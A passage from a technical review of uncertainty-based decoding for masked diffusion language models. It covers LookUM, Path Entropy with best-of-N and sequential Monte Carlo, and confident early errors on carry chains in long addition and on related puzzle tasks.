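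The paper's explanation is plausible. A process reward model learns from solutions that people or models wrote in order, with each step following from complete earlier ones. Partway through generation, a diffusion model's guesses are noisy everywhere. A line that looks wrong may be a placeholder that will change within a few steps, so a low grade is weak evidence about the finished text.

Still, the result concerns one reward model, used on a kind of text it hadn't been trained on. A grader trained on unfinished diffusion outputs might still work. Gwak, Jung and colleagues have also found a use for an external grader in this setting. Their paper, *Reward-Weighted Sampling*, applies a reward model to the whole intermediate sequence at every step and uses its grade to adjust the token predictions. The method is meant to make the order of generation less like left-to-right writing, so it doesn't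 directly test LookUM's claim.

### What the lookahead score leaves out

LookUM's score measures the uncertainty that remains and ignores how uncertain the revealed token was, which biases it toward risky guesses. In the earlier example of the sum with the missing digit (entropy 1.50) and the missing word (0.67), if the two blanks were unrelated, revealing the digit would leave 0.67 and revealing the word would leave 1.50. Revealing the digit would therefore score better, even though it provides no information about the word, only because a very uncertain position has dropped out of the average. Restricting the pool to high-certainty positions limits this bias but doesn't remove it.

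The Info-Gain Sampler corrects for this by also counting the entropy of the tokens it reveals. When the blanks are unrelated, the total is 2.17 either way, so neither choice has an advantage. In the original example, where the digit does settle the word, the total is 1.50 + 0.10 = 1.60 if the digit is revealed first and 0.67 + 1.28 = 1.95 if the word is, so revealing the digit first is still better.

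Yang and colleagues made their version of LookUM as similar to Info-Gain as they could, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of this one term. Info-Gain has the higher average in all six columns of the earlier table. The difference is largest in code, where a single wrong token can break a program. On HumanEval with SDAR-8B at one token per step, Info-Gain scores 62.2% and LookUM 38.2%. On MATH500 the two often score nearly the same.

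*TABES* (2026) also chooses tokens that reduce the entropy of the remaining blanks, but adds a penalty against collapse. A safeguard like this makes sense for any method that minimizes uncertainty, because degenerate text, like endless repetition, can be very easy to predict. To save computation, *TABES* estimates the effect of each position from a single backward pass through the model instead of testing every candidate.

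LookUM also looks only one step ahead. *Unmask the State* (2026) lists it with several newer methods that use lookahead, search or learned planning, some of which look further. Cui, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Planner-Guided Recursive Exploration for Diffusion Language Model Decoding*, argue that the token with the best immediate effect on certainty may still lead to worse text later. But when they simply extended the lookahead to more steps, performance could get worse. They attribute this to following a single fixed continuation, which can't branch again when it reaches another uncertain point.

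PRED continues the candidate paths until their scores are clearly different, and can start a new search along the way. A small trained network determines when searching is worthwhile. The network's training rewards correct final answers and penalizes extra model runs, so PRED depends on outside feedback, which LookUM was designed to avoid.

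## Ranking whole generation paths by entropy (Denoising Entropy)

At each step, LookUM compares partial texts by how uncertain the model is about the remaining text, then discards the scores. It can therefore miss an error at every step if the error makes the remaining text only slightly less certain. *Optimizing Decoding Paths in Masked Diffusion Models by Quantifying Uncertainty* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) averages the uncertainty over the whole generation instead, so that small differences can add up. Its measure, Denoising Entropy, uses only predictions that a masked diffusion model already makes.

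### State Entropy and Path Entropy

Denoising Entropy comes in two versions. State Entropy describes a partial text z. It is the mean entropy of the model's predictions over the positions that are still masked:

h(z) = (1/|M|) · Σ H(p_ℓ), summed over all positions ℓ in M

Here M is the set of masked positions, |M| is their number, and p_ℓ is the predicted distribution at position ℓ.

Path Entropy describes a complete generation, from the fully masked text to the finished output. It is the average State Entropy over all N steps:

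H_path = (1/N) · (h(z₁) + h(z₂) + … + h(z_N))

Suppose a model answers the same question twice, in four steps each time. Both paths start from the same fully masked text, so they have the same entropy at the first step, say 2.0. If the first path continues with 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, its Path Entropy, the average of the four values, is 1.0. If the second continues with 1.6, 1.4 and 0.6, its Path Entropy is 1.4, so the method ranks the first path as better.

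This average is suited to catching early errors because an early wrong token that conflicts with the rest of the answer can raise the State Entropy at every later step. A wrong token revealed in the last step doesn't change Path Entropy, because no masked positions remain. As in LookUM, a token affects the score only through the positions still masked, so Path Entropy doesn't account for how improbable the token itself was.

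### Choosing a finished path or pruning along the way

Chen and colleagues use the measure in two algorithms. One of them, entropy-based best-of-N, generates several complete outputs independently and returns the one with the lowest Path Entropy.

The other algorithm, entropy-guided sequential Monte Carlo, intervenes during generation:

1. It generates several partial texts in parallel.
2. At fixed intervals, it computes the State Entropy h of each one and gives it the weight exp(λ(1 − h/log₂ V)), where V is the size of the vocabulary and h is in bits.
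3. It draws a new set of the same size, with repeats allowed and with probabilities proportional to the weights.
4. At the end, it returns the finished text with the lowest Path Entropy.

The pruning is weak. In the experiments with large models, λ is 5 on most tasks, and the algorithm redraws its five texts only three times per generation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, log₂ V is 16.6, so a text whose average entropy is one bit lower than another's is only about 1.35 times as likely to be copied. Much of the selection may therefore happen in the last step.

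Both algorithms multiply the computation by the number of paths, but the waiting time rises less. On a small model with 256 steps, best-of-N with four parallel paths took 1.4 times as long as generating a single path, and sequential Monte Carlo took 1.5 times as long. With eight paths, they took 2.2 and 2.4 times as long.

### Why the summed entropy is only an upper bound

State Entropy treats each blank separately, although the words in a sentence depend on each other. In the earlier example, two blanks should hold "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. There are only two possible pairs, so the joint entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But each blank on its own is also an even choice between two words, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the sum over the two blanks is 1.39 nats.

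Chen and colleagues prove that this sum is never smaller than the joint entropy. The two are equal only when the blanks are independent, which is rare in language. A low sum therefore guarantees that the model is fairly certain about the whole text, but a high sum may only mean that the blanks depend on each other.

The difference matters when both blanks are filled at once. Two blanks for the results of two unrelated coin tosses also have a summed entropy of 1.39, but their joint entropy is 1.39 as well. Filling both at once is harmless for the coins, while for the cities it produces a nonexistent place half the time. State Entropy is 0.69 in both examples, so it can't distinguish the harmful case from the harmless one. Path Entropy can reflect the mistake only afterwards, if "New Angeles" makes the model less certain about the rest.

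Another result relates State Entropy to the model's training loss, the average penalty for assigning low probability to the true tokens. If the model's predictions at each step diverge from the true distribution by at most ε, the loss per token exceeds State Entropy by at most about ε + √(ε/2) · log K, where K is the vocabulary size. With K = 50,000 and ε = 0.02 nats, the bound allows a gap of 1.1 nats, which is as large as the entropy of an even choice among three tokens. The result also assumes an accurate model, and that assumption largely rules out confident errors.

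### Entropy can be too low

The main theoretical argument for reducing Path Entropy is a bound on the divergence D between real and generated paths, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

D ≥ (μ_gen − μ_ref)² / (2B²)

Here μ_gen is the mean Path Entropy of the model's generations. The reference value μ_ref is the mean Path Entropy along paths made by masking real texts step by step, and B is an upper limit on Path Entropy.

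Because the gap is squared, too little entropy counts as a departure from real text just as much as too much. Chen and colleagues argue that models usually start above the reference value because their errors lead them into unfamiliar partial texts. Lowering the entropy then helps until it reaches the reference value. They prove that, under this assumption, some λ makes the model's entropy equal to the reference entropy. Finding that λ would require measuring the reference entropy, and the experiments with large models instead set λ to 5 or 10.

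A more basic problem is that Chen and colleagues present a smaller gap as progress toward a smaller divergence, but the inequality only gives a lower bound on the divergence. If the gap is zero, the bound is D ≥ 0, which is true of any two distributions. A model could write confident falsehoods with the same average entropy as real text. The bound is also loose, since even a gap of a tenth of B implies only that the divergence is at least 0.005 nats. Matching the reference entropy is necessary for matching real text but not sufficient, so the evidence for Path Entropy has to come from experiments.

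### Perplexity and diversity

The first experiments used MDLM, a masked diffusion model with 130 million parameters trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. It generated texts of 1,024 tokens without a prompt, revealing positions in random order. Chen and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, an older autoregressive model, to measure each text's perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable. The correlation between Path Entropy and the logarithm of perplexity was between 0.85 and 0.89. They computed this correlation separately for each number of steps, so it doesn't just reflect that more steps lower both.

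They then used entropy to select texts. The table gives results for 256 steps, with the sequential Monte Carlo runs pruning every 32 steps. Diversity is the entropy of the token frequencies within a text, so repetition lowers it.

| Method | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Single path | 68.5 | 5.45 |
| Best-of-N, 4 paths | 52.3 | 5.39 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 4 paths | 47.7 | 5.40 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 8 paths | 40.4 | 5.31 |
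| Greedy search, 2 candidates | 32.7 | 5.17 |
| Greedy search, 8 candidates | 14.0 | 4.59 |
| Greedy search, 8 candidates, beam of 8 | 7.9 | 3.84 |

Pruning more often lowered perplexity further but also reduced diversity. With four paths and pruning every 8 steps, perplexity fell to 43.9 and diversity to 5.31. When sequential Monte Carlo pruned only once, halfway through, its perplexity was slightly higher than that of best-of-N (53.4 against 52.3).

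The greedy searches, which Chen and colleagues included as a warning, minimize entropy much more aggressively. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) reports that real OpenWebText passages have an average diversity of 5.43, with the middle half between 5.37 and 5.55. The four-path methods stay within that range, the eight-path version falls a little below it, and greedy search is far outside it. Greedy search's lowest perplexities are also below the 17.1 that *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) reports for real OpenWebText, which means those texts are more predictable than human writing.

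Some of the improvement in perplexity may only reflect lost variety. Pynadath and colleagues show that perplexity equals exp(D + H), where D is the divergence from the scoring model's distribution and H is the entropy of the generated text. If H falls by δ and D stays the same, perplexity shrinks by a factor of e^δ even though the texts are no closer to the scoring model's distribution. If we use diversity as a rough substitute for H, this effect explains about 14% of the drop in log perplexity for sequential Monte Carlo with four paths, 27% with eight, and 75% for the most aggressive greedy search. By this estimate, mild selection lowers perplexity mostly by bringing the texts closer to the scoring model's distribution, while strong selection lowers it mostly by reducing variety.

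Even that may be too favorable, because diversity within each text doesn't measure variety across texts, as Franca and Tong point out. To show that good perplexity and diversity scores guarantee little even together, they built a generator that endlessly cycles through the 400 most common tokens and produces the same gibberish every time. Its perplexity is 19.6 and its diversity 5.93, while Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, gets 20.7 and 5.32. The correlation that Chen and colleagues found therefore shows that texts one model writes with low uncertainty are also predictable to another model, but not that they are good, let alone correct.

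Token probabilities can also lower perplexity more than entropy does. Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use a similar pruning scheme but weight each partial text by the probabilities of the tokens revealed so far. This lowered MDLM's perplexity from 46.8 to 25.8, while entropy in the same scheme lowered it to 39.0. But diversity was lower, at 5.15 compared with 5.36 for entropy. By the same rough calculation, about half of the advantage comes from lower diversity.

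### Accuracy on reasoning and planning

Chen and colleagues next applied their algorithms to LLaDA-8B and LLaDA-1.5, on questions whose answers they could check. They used PC-Sampler as the base sampler and generated five paths per question. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | LLaDA-8B: PC-Sampler | LLaDA-8B: best-of-N | LLaDA-8B: SMC | LLaDA-1.5: PC-Sampler | LLaDA-1.5: best-of-N | LLaDA-1.5: SMC |
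|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 82.2 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
| MATH500 | 34.0 | 35.0 | 35.6 | 37.4 | 38.2 | 38.6 |
| GPQA | 28.6 | 28.8 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| Countdown | 36.3 | 42.2 | 40.4 | 35.0 | 40.2 | 39.3 |
| Sudoku | 27.6 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 33.4 | 34.2 | 33.6 |

Every score improves, but only the gains on Countdown are large, at four to six points for both models and both algorithms. The improvement on GSM8K with LLaDA-8B, from 79.3% to 81.2%, is about 25 of 1,319 problems. On MATH500, the largest gain is eight problems.

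Accuracy barely improves on GPQA. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and the models score only about four points higher. A model that is mostly guessing will often get at least one of five varied attempts right, but there is little reason to expect its uncertainty to show which one.

Pruning early with Sequential Monte Carlo has no clear advantage over choosing at the end with best-of-N. It does better on GSM8K and MATH500 but worse on Countdown, and its average gain on LLaDA-1.5 is slightly smaller (1.4 points against 1.5). If State Entropy reliably exposed early mistakes, dropping the affected paths and using the computation for others should help more than this. The gentle weights may partly explain why it doesn't.

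The candidates were probably also very similar. The models always took the most likely token, so the paths differed only in unmasking order. With one token revealed per step, the sampler randomly picked one of the two highest-ranked positions, strongly favoring the better one when their scores differed clearly. If most of the paths lead to the same answer, choosing among them can't improve the results much.

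Chen and colleagues also sampled the tokens at random on Open-dCoder, a code model with 0.5 billion parameters. The gains were largest for weak samplers. Best-of-N raised average accuracy from 5.5% to 8.6% for the confidence sampler, but only from 19.1% to 19.6% for P2, the strongest sampler. P2 already masks its least confident tokens again and regenerates them, so part of the gain from entropy selection may come from correcting errors that a better sampler wouldn't make.

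These results don't directly show how well Path Entropy separates right from wrong answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues report that lower Path Entropy goes with higher accuracy on Sudoku, but they compared values of a PC-Sampler setting that makes generation more or less sequential, not different answers to the same puzzle. Luo and colleagues came closer to testing this, using their own score. They ranked the four final texts for each question by accumulated token probability, and the top-ranked text was correct most often on both GSM8K and HumanEval. It was also correct more often than a random pick from the four. This supports using a model's own signal to choose among answers, though the signal here was token probability, not entropy.

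### The comparison with majority voting

Generating five paths takes about five times as much computation as generating one, so a fair baseline should also get five attempts. Chen and colleagues compared their algorithms with majority voting over five paths on LLaDA-8B. Voting lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on Sudoku and raised it by 1.0 on Countdown. Best-of-N by Path Entropy raised accuracy by 0.6 points on Sudoku and 5.9 on Countdown, and sequential Monte Carlo raised it by 1.6 and 4.1.

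This is good evidence for entropy on these two puzzles, but they are unusually hard for voting. Countdown often has several correct expressions for the same target, which can split the vote, and two faulty Sudoku grids are unlikely to agree in every cell. Voting works best when correct attempts end in the same short answer, as on GSM8K and MATH500. The published comparison doesn't include either of those benchmarks.

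*S³* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of what voting might achieve there. Voting over eight outputs from LLaDA-8B raised accuracy from 68.2% to 69.6% on GSM8K and from 25.6% to 28.2% on MATH500. These gains of 1.4 and 2.6 points are close to the 1.9 and 1.6 points that Chen and colleagues get from entropy-guided sequential Monte Carlo. The setups differ too much to say which method is better, but there is no evidence yet that Path Entropy beats a simple vote on mathematics.

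### Why revealing the most certain token first can fail

The table of results that supports Path Entropy also shows that revealing low-entropy tokens first can hurt accuracy. LLaDA-8B solves 48.8% of GSM8K problems when it reveals positions in random order, but 2.2% when it reveals the lowest-entropy token first. Choosing by token confidence gives 6.8%, and choosing by margin gives 11.1%.

In *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models* (2025), Huang, Liu and colleagues, who also developed PC-Sampler, explain how this can happen. A sampler that chooses the most certain tokens first tends to start at both ends of the text and work inward, so it can fill in the answer before the reasoning. It also favors spaces, punctuation and common words like "the", which are easy to predict. These tokens make up nearly 40% of the confidence sampler's choices, compared with about 20%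 of an autoregressive model's output. Accuracy on GSM8K rose steadily as Huang and colleagues made the sampler reject them more often.

A sampler that reveals the most certain tokens first may also fill much of the text with end-of-text markers, leaving little room for reasoning. This can happen because developers often fill the unused space after short answers with copies of this marker during instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. *Rainbow Padding* (2025) finds that this practice inflates the marker's probability.

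The size of the failure depends on the setup. Chen and colleagues' table gives the confidence sampler 6.8% on GSM8K. With the same model and output length, Huang and colleagues report 59.1%, and the LookUM paper reports 76.7%. Much of this gap could come from how each group treats end markers or whether it generates the text in blocks. The 2.2% therefore doesn't show how well entropy works in general. But in all three sets of results, certainty about single positions is a poor guide to a good order for step-by-step reasoning.

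Path Entropy avoids part of this problem because it ranks complete paths instead of deciding which blank to fill next. But a path that ends before any reasoning could still have a very low Path Entropy. Once a text contains many end markers, the model can predict the remaining ones with near certainty, so State Entropy drops. PC-Sampler protects against this by favoring earlier positions and penalizing common tokens. The good results on LLaDA came from applying entropy selection after such safeguards had removed many of the empty low-entropy paths.

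### Searches that rely on other signals

Two methods from 2026 also search over generation paths but rank them mostly by something other than the model's uncertainty.

*UnMaskFork* (Misaki and Akiba, 2026) builds a tree of partly masked texts. Each branch uses one of several diffusion models, such as LLaDA or the code model Dream-Coder, to reveal more tokens almost deterministically. The search completes the text from each new branch, scores it, and uses the scores to decide where to branch next. These scores come from outside the generating models. A program's score is the share of test cases it passes, and a mathematical solution's score comes from a trained process reward model.

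With 12,288 model runs per problem, UnMaskFork solved 28 of 100 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks. Best-of-N solved 19 with the same two models, tests and number of runs. The search is slow, taking about 12 minutes per problem on one H100 chip. Results on a sample of MATH problems also confirm that partly masked texts are hard to grade. With 6,144 runs, UnMaskFork solved 59% of them, while TReASURe, a search that estimates rewards on partly masked texts, solved about 10%.

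S³, a method by Bilal and colleagues, scores texts during generation without a trained reward model. It continues each of four partial texts in two ways, has the model guess the complete text for all eight, and keeps four, favoring those with high scores. At the end, it takes a majority vote. The score combines hand-written checks of whether the text looks like a worked solution, whether its equations are true, whether the final answer appears in the reasoning, and whether the text is repetitive. The model's own confidence has a weight of only 0.10 on mathematics and 0.15 on multiple-choice questions. Bilal and colleagues set the weights by hand to suit each benchmark's answer format, and note that confident outputs can still be wrong.

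S³ reached 70.2% on GSM8K and 30.2% on MATH500, 0.6 and 2.0 points better than voting over eight independent outputs. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it did worse than voting (77.9% against 79.3%). There, its score can't check any arithmetic and relies on surface features such as the presence of words like "because". On mathematics, the checks can catch errors that entropy misses. If the model writes "12 × 4 = 50" with complete certainty, Path Entropy may not rise, but a simple program can still detect the false equation.

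## Confident early errors in long addition

Long addition makes explicit which earlier tokens a mistake depended on, which is often unclear in ordinary text. A controlled study from May 2026 used it to show how a masked diffusion model can write a wrong digit early and with high confidence, before filling in the digits that would have corrected it. The researchers call this the *confidence shortcut*, in which the model commits to a plausible token without using the distant information that should determine it.

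### How a distant column decides a digit

In hand addition, what a column does with carries depends on the sum of its two digits. If they add up to ten or more, the column generates a carry whatever comes in from the right. If they add up to eight or less, it kills any incoming carry. If they add up to exactly nine, it passes the incoming carry along. All three cases occur in 1995 + 2006:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
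|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 + 2 | 9 + 0 | 9 + 0 | 5 + 6 |
| Sum | 3 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Effect on carries | kills | passes along | passes along | generates |
| Incoming carry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer digit | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The leading digit of a sum can depend on the units column, three places away in a four-digit number. A rule that adds only the leading digits writes 3 for both 1995 + 2004 and 1995 + 2005. This is correct for the first sum, 3999, but wrong for the second, 4000, where a carry from the units column reaches the leading column.

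A carry chain is a run of columns that each sum to nine, and the column just to its left is the head of the chain. While the chain's answer digits are blank, the model has to trace the carry through every column to get the head right. Once the answer digit next to the head is filled in, the problem is easy because that digit shows whether there was a carry. In the example, the hundreds column sums to nine and its answer digit is 0, so a carry must have passed through. If the answer digit were 9, there would have been no carry.

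### Results with a small model and with LLaDA

The main model has only 0.35 million parameters. The researchers trained it on 20,000 additions of random 32-digit numbers, using the standard method for masked diffusion models, which hides a random selection of answer digits and trains the model to restore them. They then used the trained model to compare two unmasking orders, each revealing one digit per step. One order starts with the digit the model is most confident about, while the other starts with the ones digit, as in hand addition.

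Long chains are rare in random numbers because only one column in ten sums to nine. At that rate, the training set should contain about 50 additions with a chain of four or more columns, and probably none with a chain of seven. Tests with chains of 28 or more therefore require the model to apply the carry rule to much longer chains than those in its training examples.

On those tests, the model gets the whole answer right 99.2% of the time in confidence order and 100% of the time from the lowest digit up. In a pooled set of 2,281 additions with various chain lengths, 18 failed in confidence order, and all 18 had a wrong digit at the head of the chain. When the model wrote that digit, typically 82% of the chain was still blank.

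LLaDA-8B Base, the version of LLaDA without instruction tuning, has the same weakness. It failed on 17 of 200 additions (8.5%) with a chain of 28 when it filled in the digits in confidence order, but on none of them when it started from the lowest digit. Fifteen of the 17 wrong answers had a wrong digit at the head of the chain. LLaDA gave these wrong digits an average probability of 0.96 when about half of the chain was still blank, so a rule that waits for 90% confidence would accept many of them.

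Confidence order still works much better than random order, in which LLaDA solved only 48.5% of the same additions. On ordinary random additions, LLaDA solved 99.5% in confidence order, so a test without planted chains would barely reveal the problem. Chain length doesn't fully explain the failures, since LLaDA failed on 13% of additions with a chain of eight but only 2.5% of those with a chain of 20.

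A similar mistake can occur in an ordinary word problem. *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Berrayana, Malon and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping question from GSM8K where the model filled in results before the numbers they depended on. It wrote 49 for 3 × 16.50 and 67 for 3 × 22.50, and got a total of $242. When made to wait for the numbers in each multiplication, the same model wrote 49.50 and 67.50 and got the correct total, $243. This single example doesn't show how common the problem is.

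Left-to-right models have a related difficulty because they must write the leading digit first. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied three models with seven or eight billion parameters, all now old. The two that write numbers one digit at a time behaved as if they checked only the next column for a carry. They did well on 147 + 293, where the tens digits alone show that there is a carry, but struggled with additions like 147 + 255, where the tens digits sum to nine and the carry depends on the units. If such a model guesses at random in these cases, it should get the first digit right about 95% of the time on random numbers. The two models scored 94.6% and 97.1%.

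Diffusion models may even learn carries better than left-to-right models. In *Masked Diffusion Training Induces Resampling-like Carry Representations in Addition*, Jeong and Park trained one-layer models of both kinds on six-digit additions with few carries, and the diffusion models did better when tested on additions with more. A diffusion model may therefore have learned the carry rule well and still make errors when it generates digits in order of confidence, which fits the perfect scores from the lowest digit up.

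### Training that favors confident positions

Random masking trains a model on many partial answers that a confidence-based sampler would never produce. Two methods are meant to bring training closer to how the model generates text.

*Stop Training for the Worst* (Kim, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) describes Progressive Unmasking, or PUMA, which changes the partial answers a model trains on. Training starts with a fully masked answer and reveals the correct tokens roughly in the order of the model's confidence. With PUMA, a model with 125 million parameters reached a given accuracy on GSM8K up to 2.3 times faster. The paper also proves that PUMA leaves the ideal predictor unchanged, because the choice of positions depends only on tokens already visible. But a real model has limited training, and PUMA gives it little practice on partial answers that rarely arise when tokens are revealed in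 this order.

Planner Aware Path Learning, or PAPL, keeps the random masks but changes how much each position counts. Peng, Bezemek and colleagues (2025), in *Planner Aware Path Learning in Diffusion Language Models Training*, give more weight to positions the model already predicts well. In the version used for the addition study, the training loss at position i is multiplied by

1 + α · pᵢ / (sum of p over all masked positions)

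where pᵢ is the probability of the correct token. Suppose three blanks have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for their correct tokens. With α = 1, the factors are 1.60, 1.33 and 1.07, so the model learns most from the blank it already finds easiest. Peng and colleagues report that PAPL raised accuracy on HumanEval from 18.5% to 20.8%, along with gains on protein sequences and general text.

Both methods lowered accuracy on long carries. On chains of 28 or more, accuracy in confidence order was 99.2% with ordinary training, 90.8% with PUMA and 2.6% with PAPL. PAPL's large drop is surprising because its reweighting is mild, with the extra weight averaging only about 3% per position at α = 1 and 30 blanks. With α = 5, the model got no answers right in confidence order at any chain length tested. Kim and colleagues had also found that PAPL did not help, and often hurt, on Sudoku and grade-school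 math.

PUMA's errors are easier to explain. In the pooled set of 2,281 additions, the PUMA model wrote the head of the chain before any digit of the chain in 751 cases (33%), compared with 0.2% for the model with ordinary training. All 751 digits fit a simple local rule that assumes an incoming carry if and only if the head column itself generates one. The assumed carry, and so the digit, was right in 441 cases and wrong in the other 310, which account for most of the model's 332 failures.

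The head column's own digits contain no information about the carry coming in from the right, so the rule amounts to guessing, and it was right 59% of the time. The confidence-based sampler wrote these digits first, but it would probably have left them until later if the model's confidence had matched that success rate.

The PUMA model can still do the addition. It solved every test addition with a long chain when it generated the digits from lowest to highest, so its failures come from the order in which it otherwise generates them. PAPL stayed inaccurate even when generating from the lowest digit up, which suggests that its training damaged its predictions.

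Neither a larger model nor more samples solved PUMA's problem. A PUMA model with 26 times as many parameters did worse on the longest chains, at 73.0%. The researchers also sampled 128 answers per problem from a small PUMA model and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. This gave 96.4% with 64 answers and 98.3% with all 128, still below the 99.2% that ordinary training achieves with one answer. Best-of-N could do no better than these figures with the same samples.

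### Mazes, nested expressions and number puzzles

The researchers repeated the comparison on four other tasks, training a separate small model for each combination of task and training method. In the maze task, the model marks every open cell as on or off the only path from start to goal. In ListOps, it evaluates a nested expression and writes down every intermediate result. For example, the expression

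(max(min(2, 5), 7) + min(3, 8)) mod 10

has the results 2, 7, 3 and 0. The other two tasks are Countdown and Sudoku.

The table compares confidence order with an order based on each task's structure. The figures are percentages of fully correct answers, except for Sudoku, where they are percentages of blank cells filled correctly.

| Task | Unmasking order | Random masks | PAPL | PUMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
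| Addition, chain of 28 or more | Confidence | 99.2 | 2.6 | 90.8 |
| | Lowest digit first | 100 | low | 100 |
| Maze, corridor of 60 or more cells | Confidence | 93.0 | 56.0 | 67.5 |
| | Dead ends first | 100 | 100 | 98.5 |
| ListOps, five levels deep | Confidence | 99.6 | 46.6 | 83.0 |
| | Innermost operations first | 99.6 | 47.8 | 78.2 |
| Countdown | Confidence | 53.0 | 51.8 | 31.7 |
| | One equation at a time | 49.7 | 46.7 | 31.4 |
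| Sudoku | Confidence | 62.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
| | Order of a logical solver | 57.8 | 58.1 | 63.1 |

Mazes resemble addition because a corridor belongs to the path only if it leads to the goal, which may depend on a junction far away. The better order first fills in dead ends, which can't be part of the path unless they contain the start or the goal. Filling in one dead end can expose another, until only the path remains. With this order, even the PAPL model solves every maze in the test, so it had learned to label the cells but was labeling them in a bad order.

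On ListOps, a better order doesn't fix the models trained with PAPL or PUMA, which make more mistakes than the ordinary model even when the inner results are already in place. All three models do poorly on expressions one level deeper than any in training (33.0%, 23.0% and 20.3% in confidence order), so ordinary training doesn't teach a fully general procedure either.

On Countdown, PUMA does worst on puzzles that should be easy, those with at least 11 solutions listed in the dataset. It solves 36.4% of them, while each of the other two models solves 98.1%. But when half the tokens of a correct solution are already in place, PUMA completes 99.9% of these puzzles, so its trouble is with starting a solution. This may be because many different openings work and the model mixes parts that don't belong together.

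Sudoku shows the opposite pattern. Of the orders in the table, filling the cells the model is most confident about first works best for all three models, and PUMA beats ordinary training by 12 points. The visible digits often already determine these cells, and filling them narrows the choices elsewhere. The logical solver's order works less well, perhaps because the solver sometimes tries a digit and backtracks if it fails, which the model can't do.

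Results from Berrayana and colleagues also suggest that the best order depends on the task. With safeguards against early end markers, LLaDA solved 77.0% of GSM8K problems when generating from left to right and 63.8% in confidence order. On Sudoku, it filled in 21.7% of cells correctly from left to right and 39.6% in confidence order.

### Rechecking a finished answer

Some confident errors can be detected once the answer is complete. The researchers tested this with leave-one-out correction, which masks each digit of the finished answer in turn and measures the probability the model assigns to that digit given all the others. It then replaces the least likely digit with the model's most probable alternative and repeats the check until nothing changes.

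For the PUMA model, this raised accuracy on chains of 28 or more from 90.1% in this test to 99.9%. Remasking digits during generation helped less, raising accuracy to 95.1% at best. That result came from PRISM, a method from *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction* (2025) that trains a model to estimate how likely each token is given the others, without masking every token in turn.

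Leave-one-out works here because the evidence for the right digit is next to the wrong one. Suppose the model wrote 3001 for 1995 + 2006. With the 3 masked, the 0 in the hundreds column implies a carry into the thousands column, so the model can predict 4. Each round of checking takes one model run per digit, or 33 runs for a 33-digit answer. Correcting one digit takes at least two rounds, one to find it and one to confirm that nothing else changes, so it takes at least twice as many runs as generating the answer.

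The same procedure barely helped in mazes. On corridors of 60 or more cells, accuracy stayed at 93.0% for ordinary training and 56.0% for PAPL, and rose only from 67.5% to 68.5% for PUMA.

When the model wrongly marks a long corridor of the maze as off the path, the errors support one another. Masking one cell in the middle leaves both its neighbors marked as off the path. A path can't pass through that cell without passing through its neighbors, so the model confidently restores the wrong label. The same happens for every cell inside the corridor. To expose the error, a check would have to mask the whole corridor at once or compare it with the rest of the maze.

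Another limit of leave-one-out is that rechecking digits with the same model helps little if the model's predictions are unreliable even when the surrounding digits are available. On long additions, correction raised PAPL's accuracy only from 2.7% to 3.1%.

### What an uncertainty score would need to detect

These experiments test token confidence as a rule for choosing what to reveal next. They don't test whether a sequence-level uncertainty score, such as those used by LookUM and Path Entropy, would catch the resulting errors. In the LookUM experiments, errors planted by GPT-4o raised later entropy, but in long addition the model itself produces the wrong digits at the heads of carry chains. A direct test would take the additions PUMA got wrong, put the wrong digit and then the right one at the head of the carry chain, and compare the entropy of the remaining blanks.

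The result would depend on how the model handles the contradiction. If it starts the answer to 1995 + 2006 with a 3, that digit implies that no carry came in, so the hundreds digit should be 9, but the columns to the right imply that it should be 0. A model that uses both clues becomes uncertain, while one that uses only one of them can remain certain, in which case the entropy doesn't reveal the error.

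Even if the model becomes uncertain, averaging over the blank digits can hide it. Suppose 30 digits are still blank, and the wrong head turns one of them from a certainty into an even choice between two digits. The entropy of that digit rises by 0.69 nats, but the average rises by only 0.023. With λ = 0.1, LookUM would be just 1.26 times as likely to choose the correct partial answer as the wrong one. If 28 of the 30 blanks became even choices, it would be more than 600 times as likely. LookUM could catch the error easily if the uncertainty spread along the chain, but would often miss it if only one digit were affected.

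Path Entropy has a better chance of catching a single uncertain digit. A confidence-based sampler leaves uncertain positions until last, so this digit would stay in the average while the others dropped out. Its contribution to the average would grow from 0.023 nats with 30 blanks left to 0.69 with one. But the signal would come only after the sampler had filled in most of the answer. Once the answer is complete, the State Entropy that Chen and colleagues use has no blanks left to measure, so any later check has to mask part of the answer again, as leave-one-out does.

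A more direct check would ask, before the model commits to a digit, whether information that is still missing could change it. Berrayana and colleagues derive a condition under which it can't. Let m be the margin between the top two tokens at a position. Let μ be the largest change in that position's prediction, measured as a divergence in nats, that revealing the true token at any one other blank would cause. If

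m > √(2μ)

then no single revelation can change the top token. Applied to the head of a carry chain, the condition shows how little high confidence can mean. Suppose the model gives 3 a probability of 0.96 and the correct 4 a probability of 0.04, for a margin of 0.92. If revealing the neighboring 0 makes the model certain of 4, the divergence is ln(1/0.04), or 3.2 nats. The margin would then have to exceed 2.5, which is impossible because a margin is never greater than 1.

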